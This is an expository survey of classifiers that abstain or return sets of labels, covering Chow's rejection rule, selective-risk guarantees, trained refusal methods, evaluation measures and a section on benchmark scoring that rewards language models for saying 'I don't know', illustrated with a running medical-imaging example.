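# Classifiers that abstain or return sets of labels: methods, guarantees and trade-offs

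## What an abstaining or set-valued classifier does

Classification means assigning an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed list of categories, called labels. A classifier learns to do this from examples that people have already labelled. Most classifiers return exactly one label for every input, even when none fits well. An abstaining classifier may instead withhold a label, which researchers also call rejection. A set-valued classifier returns a set of candidate labels for an input that has one true label. Research on abstention goes back to the 1950s. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) attribute the recent revival of interest to the growing number of applications, some in fields such as medical diagnosis, where a wrong prediction can do serious harm.

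### One label per input

An ordinary classifier is a function h that gives each input x one of L labels. Its error rate, P(Y ≠ h(X)), is the probability that h returns a label other than the true label Y for a new input X. Most modern classifiers first estimate, for each label, the probability that it is the true one given the input, and then return the label with the highest estimate. These estimates, called label probabilities, sum to one.

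A medical image classifier will serve as the running example. It distinguishes five conditions, A to E, and each patient has exactly one of them. For one particular image its label probabilities are:

| Condition | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

An ordinary classifier reports A. If the estimates are accurate, A is wrong for half of all images like this one, and a doctor who sees only A cannot tell this case from one where A had a probability of 0.99.

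Such cases are common in medicine. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that a single skin image can support several clinically plausible labels. Dermatologists are used to writing a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of candidate conditions. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) used such lists as its reference standard. Each dermatologist on a panel of three ranked candidate conditions, and the researchers added up the votes by rank. The pooled lists were more reproducible than individual dermatologists' lists (0.73 against 0.62).

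### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

Some classification errors come from ambiguous inputs. In *Set-valued classification* (2021), Chzhen, Denis and colleagues contrast handwritten digits, where error rates had fallen below 1% by 2012, with ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs on which a leading 2017 network still erred about 20% of the time. They attribute much of that error to the photographs. One shows an antelope that could be an impala, a gazelle or a hartebeest. In others, blur or an obstruction hides the detail needed to identify the object. The dataset accepts only one label for each photograph, so any classifier that must name a single label will get some of these wrong.

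Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of network on a public collection of skin-lesion images and found 823 images that all of them got wrong. If the errors had fallen on images at random, the expected number would have been between about 0 and 3. Networks trained on the same data tend to share mistakes anyway, so dermatologists' diagnoses give better evidence that the images themselves are hard. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years of experience, diagnosed 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their diagnoses matched the reference label 29.6% of the time on the difficult images and 66.2% on the others, and they also agreed less with one another on the difficult ones. Poor image quality accounts for part of this. The dermatologists flagged 18 of the 270 images as too blurred or otherwise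 too poor to diagnose, and low-quality images were more common in the difficult group.

An unfamiliar input causes a different kind of error. If someone gives the five-condition classifier an image of a sixth disease, it still computes probabilities for its five conditions that sum to one. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) argue that confident errors occur because the probabilities rank the known labels against each other, and a label can score far above the others without being a good match.

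The researchers tested this on photographs of birds, using 100 species for training and holding back another 100. A standard rule that refuses low-confidence inputs still accepted, as members of a known species, 44% of the held-back birds to which the classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.9. For aircraft, it accepted 87% of the equivalent images. Replacing an older network with a stronger one that produced better image features raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly from 10% to 50%, but it also raised the share of confidently misjudged unknown aircraft that the system accepted from 48% to 87%. The benchmark favours unknown classes that resemble the known ones, so these figures are for hard cases.

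Data can also be unfamiliar in a milder way, when the labels stay the same and the source changes. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. The networks had to decide whether each image showed a collapsed lung and whether it showed fluid around the lungs. On the decisions they got wrong, their average confidence ranged from 0.70 to 0.83, depending on the network and the condition. (In a yes-or-no decision, confidence in the chosen answer cannot fall below 0.5, so the scale is shorter than it looks.)

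Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish novelty rejection, where a model abstains because an input is too unlike the training data, from ambiguity rejection, where it abstains because it cannot recover the relation between input and label in some region of the input space. In their account, ambiguity can come from overlapping classes or from a model too simple for its task, such as one that draws a straight boundary where the true one curves.

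### Declining to answer and returning several labels

Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, writes an abstaining classifier as an ordinary classifier f paired with a function g that gives each input an uncertainty score. If g(x) is at most a threshold τ, the system returns f(x). Otherwise it returns ⊥, meaning "no label", and whoever runs the system decides what to do next. In medical imaging, for example, a specialist may read the image or the patient may have another test.

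A set-valued classifier is a function Γ (gamma) that maps each input to a subset of the labels. With five conditions, A to E, there are 2⁵ = 32 subsets, including the empty set and the full set. The set {A, B} rules out C, D and E without choosing between A and B, which the classifier could not express by returning only A or by abstaining. Chzhen and colleagues compare this to a botanist looking at a phone picture of a single flower, who may not be able to name the species but can usually narrow it down to a handful.

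Abstention is a special case of returning a set of labels. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, treat a refusal as the set of all labels, since both leave every possibility open. On that reading, an abstaining classifier for the five conditions is a set-valued classifier with only six possible outputs: {A}, {B}, {C}, {D}, {E} and {A, B, C, D, E}.

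One can also turn a set-valued classifier into an abstaining one by accepting its output when the set has exactly one label and refusing otherwise. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) does this for problems with two labels. In such problems, a set containing both labels gives no information about which is correct, so sets offer little beyond abstention. Their advantage begins with three labels. Some methods produce an empty set when no label reaches their threshold. An empty set is always wrong as a prediction, since the input has a true label, so it is natural to count it as a refusal.

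All these methods must balance what Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, call correctness and precision. Adding a label never makes a set less likely to contain the truth, but always makes it less specific. A set of every label is therefore never wrong, but tells the user nothing. An ordinary classifier has an obvious target, the lowest possible error rate. There is no neutral way to weigh correctness against precision, so someone who builds a set-valued classifier must first decide how many extra labels to accept in order to avoid an error. Chzhen and colleagues insist that no single formulation is best for every use.

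### Measures, and the two meanings of "coverage"

The two basic measures of a set-valued classifier are its error rate, P(Y ∉ Γ(X)), the probability that the set does not contain the true label, and its average set size, which Sadinle and colleagues call ambiguity. Coverage is one minus the error rate. The usual measures of an abstaining classifier are its answer rate, the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate on those inputs.

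Suppose an abstaining classifier for the five conditions receives 100 images. It answers on 80, gets 4 of those wrong, and abstains on the other 20. Each abstention counts as returning the full set of five labels.

| Measure | What it is | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | answered inputs / all inputs | 80/100 = 80% |
| Selective risk | wrong answers / answered inputs | 4/80 = 5% |
| Error rate | sets without the true label / all inputs | 4/100 = 4% |
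| Coverage | sets with the true label / all inputs | 96/100 = 96% |
| Average set size | labels returned / all inputs | (80 × 1 + 20 × 5)/100 = 1.8 |

None of these figures is very informative on its own, because a classifier can reach a very low selective risk by answering only on the easiest tenth of its inputs, and a set-valued one can reach 100% coverage by returning all five labels every time.

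"Coverage" has two meanings in this literature. In work on selective classification (another name for classification with abstention), it means the share of inputs that get an answer. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) uses it this way when it describes methods that fix a target coverage and then minimise risk. In conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out labelled examples to build sets that contain the true label with a chosen probability, coverage means the probability that the set contains the true label. Rabanser uses both senses within a few paragraphs. The classifier in the table has a coverage of 80% in the first sense and 96% in the second. The two move in opposite directions. If the classifier refuses ten more images, one of which it would have got wrong, the answer rate drops to 70% while the probability that the set contains the true label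 rises to 97%. From here on, "coverage" means the probability that the returned set contains the true label.

### Multi-label and partial-label problems

Set-valued classification is easy to confuse with multi-label classification, in which an input can have several true labels at once, as when a patient has both diabetes and pneumonia. A multi-label classifier that returns {A, B} predicts that both labels are true, whereas a set-valued classifier that returns {A, B} predicts that the one true label is either A or B. Chzhen and colleagues suggest telling the problems apart by checking whether each training example carries one label or a set of labels. When there is only one true label, the label probabilities sum to one. In a multi-label problem, each label has its own probability of being present, so the total can exceed one.

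Some images in real datasets have more than one correct label. One ImageNet photograph shows a banana, an orange and a green apple, but its official label is just "banana". The "one true label" for such a picture is a convention of the dataset.

In partial-label learning, each training example comes with a set of candidate labels, only one of which is true, and the algorithm is not told which. For *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such a dataset by asking ten online workers to label each training image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and letting them choose more than one label when unsure. They collected 502,190 candidate sets containing 712,109 labels, or about 1.4 labels per set. Some of the sets did not include the true label. A classifier trained this way still returns a single label for each new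 input.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty about a label can have two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even if the true label probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is about those probabilities themselves, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers. The first is whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails. Even a perfect model of the toss can give only probabilities, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. The second is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure, but could find the answer in a dictionary, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

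The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how one frames the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that anyone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance. For classifiers, *JUCAL* (2026) observes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, because it changes the input that the probabilities depend on. For example, a blurred skin photograph may leave two diagnoses open however much training data there is, but a sharper photograph or a biopsy may settle the question.

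*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty can't in general be defined as the part that goes away with more training data, though that definition is also common. The proof uses a small counterexample with two kinds of input. All the training examples are of the first kind, and their labels are fair coin flips. Inputs of the second kind all have the same label, but it is unknown. More examples of the first kind give no information about that label, while a single example of the second kind reveals it. The uncertainty is due to a lack of knowledge, but only data from outside the training distribution can remove it. A hospital that keeps collecting scans only of adults may have a similar problem with scans of children.

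The five probabilities in the running example could reflect either kind of uncertainty. They could be nearly exact, learned from thousands of similar images in which half the patients had A, or a rough guess based on a dozen images. Because the probabilities alone don't distinguish these cases, some classifiers replace them with a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions, all of which they treat as possible.

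## Refusing to answer: rejection rules and how they are learned

An abstaining classifier needs a rule for when to refuse. C. K. Chow derived the best one in 1957, for machines that read printed characters, and in 1970 he described how errors and refusals trade off under it. Most later methods build on his derivation, although it starts from the true label probabilities, which no real classifier has.

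### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs c, a number between 0 and 1. If label k has probability p_k, answering k has an expected cost of 1 − p_k. The best label to answer with is therefore the most probable one, whose probability is p_max. A refusal costs c whatever the true label is. Answering costs no more than refusing when 1 − p_max ≤ c, that is, when

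p_max ≥ 1 − c.

This choice minimises the expected cost for every input separately, so it also minimises the average over all inputs.

In the running example, condition A has a probability of 0.50, so answering A has an expected loss of 0.50. The classifier refuses at c = 0.3, where the threshold is 0.7, but answers A at c = 0.6, where the threshold is 0.4. With five labels, the highest probability is never below 0.2, so the classifier never refuses when c exceeds 0.8.

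Only the relative losses from errors and rejections matter (Hellman and Raviv, 1970, *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*). If a wrong diagnosis does 50 times as much damage as sending an image to a specialist, c is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.98. The rule uses only the top probability, so it treats the example image, where B is a plausible alternative and E is almost ruled out, the same as one where B, C, D and E share the other half equally.

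The rule can stop being optimal when estimates replace the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* shows this and proposes a separate threshold for each label. For instance, if a model overstates its confidence in label A but not in label B, a higher threshold for A can partly correct for this. Separate thresholds performed better in tests on satellite and aerial images.

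### Three ways to state the goal

It is often hard to put a price on a refusal. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compare Chow's formulation with two that need no price. One sets a limit on selective risk and answers as many inputs as that limit allows. The other sets a minimum answer rate and makes selective risk as low as possible. (They call the latter the bounded-abstention model. Their preprint, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), called it bounded-coverage, using "coverage" for the answer rate.)

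They prove that all three goals lead to the same kind of rule. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss, answers if that loss is below a threshold and refuses if it is above. For inputs exactly at the threshold, it may have to decide at random whether to answer, with some fixed probability. When all errors cost the same, the expected loss is 1 − p_max, and when refusing has a fixed cost c, the threshold is c. Together, these conditions give Chow's rule. Under the other two goals, the threshold depends on what other inputs the classifier receives.

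Suppose a clinic's images fall into four equally common groups, whose top labels have probabilities of 0.98, 0.90, 0.74 and 0.50. The running example belongs to the last group.

| Goal | Images answered | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal costs 0.3 | First three groups | 75% | 12.7% |
| Selective risk of at most 10% | First two groups and half of the third | 62.5% | 10% |
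| Answer rate of at least 70% | First two groups and 80% of the third | 70% | 11.7% |

In the second row, the classifier answers images from the third group, despite a 26% chance of error on each, because the easy images bring the average error down to 10%. A clinic that chooses this limit is in effect treating a refusal as 0.26 times as bad as a wrong answer. If the clinic later received more easy images, the same limit would let the classifier answer more of the third group. The random choice within the third group arises because the example has only four distinct probabilities. Real scores rarely tie, so this choice matters little in practice.

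A classifier can therefore refuse optimally without the label probabilities, as long as it can rank inputs by expected loss. Franc and his co-authors give two algorithms that learn such a ranking score from examples, for any existing classifier, including one whose internal workings are hidden.

### Refusing in order to make no errors

Chow's rule allows some errors when refusing would carry a larger penalty. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked when a classifier could avoid errors altogether. They assume two labels and no noise, meaning that some function in a known family gives the correct label for every input. The classifier discards every function that mislabels a training example, then answers a new input only if all the remaining functions agree on its label. Its answers are never wrong because the correct function is never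 discarded.

For example, suppose everyone whose reading on a blood test is above some unknown cutoff has a disease, and nobody below it does. If the highest reading from a healthy patient in the training data is 4.1 and the lowest from a sick patient is 4.6, any cutoff between the two fits the data. The classifier predicts "healthy" for readings up to 4.1 and "sick" for readings of 4.6 or higher, and refuses to answer in between.

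No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more often. If a rival answered an input on which two surviving functions disagree, the function that contradicts its answer could be the true one. For a finite family of |F| functions and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the answer rate is at least

1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the guaranteed coverage is 92.6% for 100 functions and 30% for 1,000 functions. Equivalent bounds for classifiers that must always answer depend on the number of functions only through its logarithm, so a guarantee of no errors needs far more data. El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that their bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

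For infinite families of classifiers, there may be no guaranteed answer rate. One counterexample uses straight-line classifiers and places all the inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with the true line passing between them. On each side, the region where all surviving lines agree is a polygon with its corners on the arc. A new input has zero probability of landing in that region, so the classifier refuses everything, however many examples it has seen. This is a worst case. If the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, linear classifiers have a guaranteed answer rate that rises with more data. The computation is also manageable. The classifier adds the new input to the training set with each label in turn, and refuses if a straight boundary can separate the two classes both times.

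This theory would not help with an image like the running example, even if there were only two labels. If A is the correct label for half of all such images, no function of the image is always right. Disagreement between the surviving functions is epistemic uncertainty, but the uncertainty about this image is aleatoric if its probabilities are accurate.

In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv allow noise and accept a weaker goal. Their classifier matches the best function in the family on the inputs it answers, though that function may make errors. The share of refused inputs shrinks as data accumulates. The exact method requires finding the function with the fewest training errors, which is computationally hard when labels are noisy, so they tested an approximation. It consistently outperformed a rule that refuses inputs close to the decision boundary.

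### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method works with a neural network that is already trained. The user chooses a maximum selective risk r* and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The method needs m labelled examples that played no part in training, and a confidence score, such as the network's highest label probability. It then searches for a threshold:

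1. Sort the examples by confidence.
2. Set the threshold in the middle, so that the network answers on the more confident half. Count the answers, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. From n and k, compute an upper bound b on the true selective risk.
4. If b is below r*, lower the threshold so that the network answers more. Otherwise raise it. Repeat from the counting step, halving the remaining range each time, for log₂ m steps (rounded up).

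The bound b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉, with j running from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate is b. That probability is even lower if the true rate is higher than b. Each threshold the search tries adds another chance of being misled by luck, so the formula divides δ by the number of steps.

The original experiments used δ = 0.001. On the ten-category CIFAR-10 dataset, they used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. A binary search over the first 5,000 therefore took 13 steps. With a target error rate of 2%, the search tested answering half of the images, then three quarters, then seven eighths, which was too many, and settled on 84.8%. About 68 of those roughly 4,240 answers (1.6%) were wrong. On the test images, the network answered 84.7% and got 1.5%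 of its answers wrong.

These results are now history, since the networks are far behind current ones, but they show how much a low selective risk cost in refusals:

| Task (2017) | Target risk | Test answer rate | Test selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet, one guess | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, five guesses | 2% | 59.4% | 1.9% |

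The last row gives the paper's main result, a 2% error rate guaranteed with 99.9% probability. In that row, an answer counts as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses.

The paper's printed guarantees are stronger than its formula supports. For the CIFAR-10 example, the paper reports a bound of 1.99%, but the formula gives about 2.5% for 68 errors in 4,240 answers. The same calculation gives about 2.3% for the headline result. This does not affect the theorem, and test errors stayed below target in every row above. Someone who needed the full 99.9% assurance would have to set a higher threshold and accept more refusals.

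The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. It holds for any confidence score, even a useless one, but with a poor score the network may be able to answer very few inputs safely. Like the 10% limit in the clinic example, it applies to the average over all answers. The network reports A for the five-condition image only if the search yields a threshold of 0.50 or lower, which depends on the other images in the set.

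The method maximises the answer rate but does not guarantee a minimum. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) bounds three quantities at once: the selective risk, the answer rate, and a measure of usefulness equal to the total value of the answers minus a penalty for each refusal. The procedure tests a grid of settings and reports failure if none meets the limits on both risk and answer rate.

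Such guarantees are harder to give when the answer rate is low, because fewer answered examples are available for estimating the risk. In the standard construction, which Yu and Liu use as a comparison, the safety margin grows in proportion to 1/π, where π is the minimum answer rate. Their method reduces this factor to 1/√π, so when π is 4%, the factor is 5 instead of 25. On COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes, their method widened the range of answer rates for which it could give a guarantee by 22 percentage points. A simpler bound did better on ADE20K, another image collection.

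### Training the refusal with the classifier

Training a network to answer every input spends effort on inputs that it will later refuse. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) compares this to an exam with ten questions, one per topic, where students must choose five to answer. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably beat one who studies all ten.

SelectiveNet is a network with three outputs that share most of their layers. The first, f, predicts the label. The second, g, is a number between 0 and 1 that decides whether to answer. The third, h, also predicts the label but serves only during training. For a target answer rate q, training minimises

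α [ Σ g(xᵢ)ℓᵢ / Σ g(xᵢ) + λ max(0, q − ḡ)² ] + (1 − α) L_h.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss of f on example i, ḡ is the average of g, and L_h is the ordinary loss of h on all examples. The first term is the selective risk, with each example weighted by g. The second penalises the network for answering too rarely. With the published setting λ = 32, the penalty is 0.32 for a network that should answer 80% of inputs but has an average g of 0.7. The third term makes the shared layers learn from every example. Without it, the network would concentrate on part of the training set before it had learned useful features.

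The trained network often misses its target answer rate. On CIFAR-10, a version trained to answer 70% of inputs answered 77% of the test images, and one trained to answer 95% answered 91%. A plain confidence threshold set on the training images did worse, answering 60% and 82% for the same targets. Setting the threshold on g after training, using new images that need no labels, corrects this. With 5,000 such images, the answer rate is within about two percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

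During training, SelectiveNet also uses g only to weight examples, not to reject them. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) replaces these weights with yes-or-no decisions in a way that still allows ordinary gradient-based training.

Another method, Deep Gamblers, adds "refuse" as an extra class. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes the network as betting on its predictions, with a payoff o that controls how readily it bets. The network divides one unit between the labels and a reserve, and the loss is −log(o·s_y + s_⊥), where s_y is the stake on the true label and s_⊥ is the reserve. For the running example, the best division at o = 2.5 puts 0.17 on A and keeps 0.83 in reserve. At o = 4, it puts 0.42 on A, 0.22 on B and 0.04 on C, and keeps 0.32 in reserve. The classifier refuses when the reserve exceeds a chosen threshold.

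One can also try to minimise Chow's cost directly. But this cost is always 0, c or 1, so a small change in the network's weights usually leaves it unchanged. Its gradient is then zero, which gradient descent cannot use. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it with unlimited data and a flexible enough model produces the rule that minimises the original cost, which in this case is Chow's rule.

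For example, take a network whose outputs s, one for each label plus one for refusal, sum to one, and train it with the loss −log s_y − (1 − c) log s_⊥. For an input with label probabilities p_k, the loss is lowest when s_k = p_k/(2 − c) and s_⊥ = (1 − c)/(2 − c). The refusal output is then the largest exactly when p_max < 1 − c, so this surrogate is consistent. In the running example:

| Refusal cost | Output for A | Output for refusal | Decision |
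|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.41 | Refuse |
| c = 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.29 | Answer A |

Consistency guarantees nothing about a particular network trained on limited data. These methods also fix the refusal cost c at training, a practical drawback that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* raises. A hospital that changed c would have to retrain the network, whereas with Chow's rule it would only have to move a threshold.

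### Does trained refusal beat a confidence threshold?

In published comparisons, trained refusal usually has an advantage, but it is small in absolute terms. When SelectiveNet answered 70% of the CIFAR-10 test images, 0.32% of its answers were wrong, against 0.42% for a threshold on the highest label probability. This is about a quarter fewer errors, but only 22 instead of 29 in 7,000 answers.

*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) introduced a further method, which also has an extra refusal class and uses the network's own predictions during training. It reports these error rates on CIFAR-10, taking the figures for the older methods from their original papers:

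| Answer rate | Self-adaptive training | Deep Gamblers | SelectiveNet | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.05% | 6.12% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 95% | 3.37% | 3.49% | 4.16% | 4.55% |
| 90% | 1.93% | 2.19% | 2.43% | 2.89% |

The first row shows that self-adaptive training and Deep Gamblers already make fewer errors when they answer everything, so part of their lead comes from better classification. Dividing each method's error rate at 90% coverage by its error rate at 100% compares the refusals more fairly. This ratio is 32% for self-adaptive training, 36% for both Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet, and 43% for the confidence threshold. On this measure, Deep Gamblers has no lead over SelectiveNet, but all three trained methods still beat the threshold. The evidence is thin because every figure comes from researchers presenting a trained method of their own.

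Trained methods also take more work. When *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) reran SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, both needed their settings and thresholds tuned by brute force on held-out data.

More recently, Rabanser obtained state-of-the-art results without changing the network's design or loss. His method saves copies of the network during training and rejects inputs on which the copies' predictions differ. This weakens the case for special training, especially where the acceptable error rate may change after deployment.

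### The same threshold for language models

A language model can also refuse by replying "I don't know", but the tests that developers use to compare models rarely reward it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason models still confidently state falsehoods after training that should discourage it.

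They propose adding an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose best answer has probability p of being correct then expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p > t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it loses 9. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Ordinary right-or-wrong marking corresponds to t = 0.

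This is Chow's rule on a different scale. "I don't know" scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points less. Dividing both differences by 1/(1 − t) gives a loss of 1 for an error and c = 1 − t for a refusal, so Chow's threshold, 1 − c, equals t.

Scoring with points leads to the same two decisions in the running example. A refusal cost of 0.3 corresponds to t = 0.7 and a penalty of 2.33 points. Answering A, which has probability 0.50, then has an expected score of −0.67, so refusing is better. A refusal cost of 0.6 corresponds to t = 0.4 and a penalty of 0.67 points. Answering A then has an expected score of +0.17, so answering is better.

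Exams have long penalised wrong answers, and researchers had already used such penalties in tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt them and to state in each question the threshold t, the confidence above which answering raises the expected score. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one will each do better under some penalties and worse under others. Stating the threshold lets a single model adjust its behaviour and do well at every value of t, but only if its confidence helps separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is 95% confident in everything it writes will answer every question at t = 0.9 and lose 9 points for each mistake.

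## How well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones

A classifier's confidence score ranks its inputs, and a threshold sets how far down that ranking it keeps answering. If wrong answers rank near the top, no threshold can remove them without also removing most of the right ones, so the ranking limits how well any refusal rule, including Chow's, can work.

### Accuracy against answer rate

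If the five-condition classifier labels ten images and a laboratory later establishes which labels were right, we can sort the images by the classifier's confidence, highest first, and calculate the accuracy on the first image, the first two, and so on.

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Answer rate | Accuracy so far | Ideal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 100% | 100% |
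| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.94 | right | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.91 | wrong | 40% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 60% | 83% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.71 | right | 70% | 86% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.62 | right | 80% | 88% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.50 | wrong | 90% | 78% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.41 | right | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The ninth image is the running example, whose patient turned out to have B. Plotting the fifth column against the fourth gives the curve of accuracy against answer rate, and each threshold corresponds to one point on it. With a threshold of 0.85, the classifier refuses half the images, but its accuracy on the rest is 80%, the same as if it had answered all ten, because one of the answers it keeps is the confident mistake at rank 4.

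The last column shows the best accuracy that any ranking could achieve for this classifier. An ideal ranking puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy on all inputs is a, the ideal ranking gives 100% accuracy up to an answer rate of a. At a higher answer rate r, the answers include some wrong ones and accuracy falls to a/r, which here is 0.8/0.9 = 89% for nine images. Ranking makes no difference when the classifier answers everything, so the right-hand end of the curve is always at a.

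### Measures that reduce the curve to one number

Researchers usually compare classifiers by a single figure. Four are common:

- The area under the risk curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all answer rates. Some papers use the area under the accuracy curve instead, which is one minus this.
- The excess area (E-AURC) is the AURC minus the AURC of the ideal ranking.
- AUROC, in this setting, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5.
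- AUGRC multiplies selective risk by the answer rate before averaging. The product is the share of all inputs, refused ones included, that get a wrong answer.

The next table moves the two wrong answers to different ranks and leaves everything else alone.

| Ranks of the wrong answers | AURC | E-AURC | AUROC | AUGRC | Selective risk at 30% answered | Selective risk at 90% answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
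| 9 and 10 (ideal) | 3.1% | 0% | 1.000 | 3% | 0% | 11% |
| 4 and 9 | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.625 | 9% | 0% | 22% |
| 5 and 7 | 13.2% | 10.1% | 0.563 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 3 and 10 | 15.3% | 12.2% | 0.625 | 9% | 33% | 11% |

The order with errors at ranks 3 and 10 has the worst AURC, because an early error is a large share of the answers when few are given. Its AUROC and AUGRC are the same as those of the order with errors at ranks 4 and 9, since both measures let a well placed error make up for a badly placed one. For classifiers of equal accuracy, AUROC and AUGRC always rank them the same way. For a clinic that wants answers on 90% of its images, the order with errors at ranks 3 and 10 is as good as the ideal, despite its AURC. Anyone who knows roughly what answer rate they need is better off reading the curve at that point.

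*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) reviews the objections to each measure. The main objection to the plain area is that it favours classifiers that are already accurate when they answer everything. With many inputs, a classifier that is 95% accurate and uses random numbers as confidence scores has an AURC of 5%. One that is 60% accurate and ranks its answers perfectly has a worse AURC, 9.4%, even though it could answer 60% of its inputs without a mistake.

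Subtracting the ideal area only partly solves this. Random scores give an E-AURC of −a ln a, which is 0.05 for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 0.31 for one with 60%. An E-AURC of 0.05 therefore means a useless ranking for the first classifier but a good one for the second. AUROC avoids this problem, but it ignores accuracy altogether, and a method tuned to raise it can end up with a worse AURC. In the table, moving the errors from ranks 5 and 7 to ranks 3 and 10 improves AUROC but worsens AURC.

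### Where the gap to the ideal comes from

The selective classification gap is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at a given answer rate. Rabanser and Papernot prove that this gap is at most the sum of five terms.

| Term | What it measures | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Average probability that even the best label is wrong, over the answered inputs | Nothing for a fixed input; repeated labelling shows how large it is |
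| Limited capacity | How far the classifier falls short of the best possible one on those inputs | A larger or better pretrained model |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by answering the wrong inputs | Ensembles, or scores that use the network's internal features |
| Sampling noise | Chance variation from a finite test set, which shrinks with the square root of its size | More labelled examples |
| Optimisation and shift | Imperfect training, and data that differ from the training data | Better training, adaptation to the new data |

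In the clinic example from the previous section, four equal groups of images have top probabilities of 0.98, 0.90, 0.74 and 0.50, so accuracy on all images is 78%. At an answer rate of 75%, the ideal accuracy is 100%. A classifier whose confidence scores equal these probabilities answers the first three groups and gets 87.3% right. The whole gap of 12.7 points is Bayes noise, because no better ranking is possible. The ideal curve assumes that the 26% of images in the third group whose top label is wrong can be identified in advance, but nothing in the images distinguishes them from the rest of the group.

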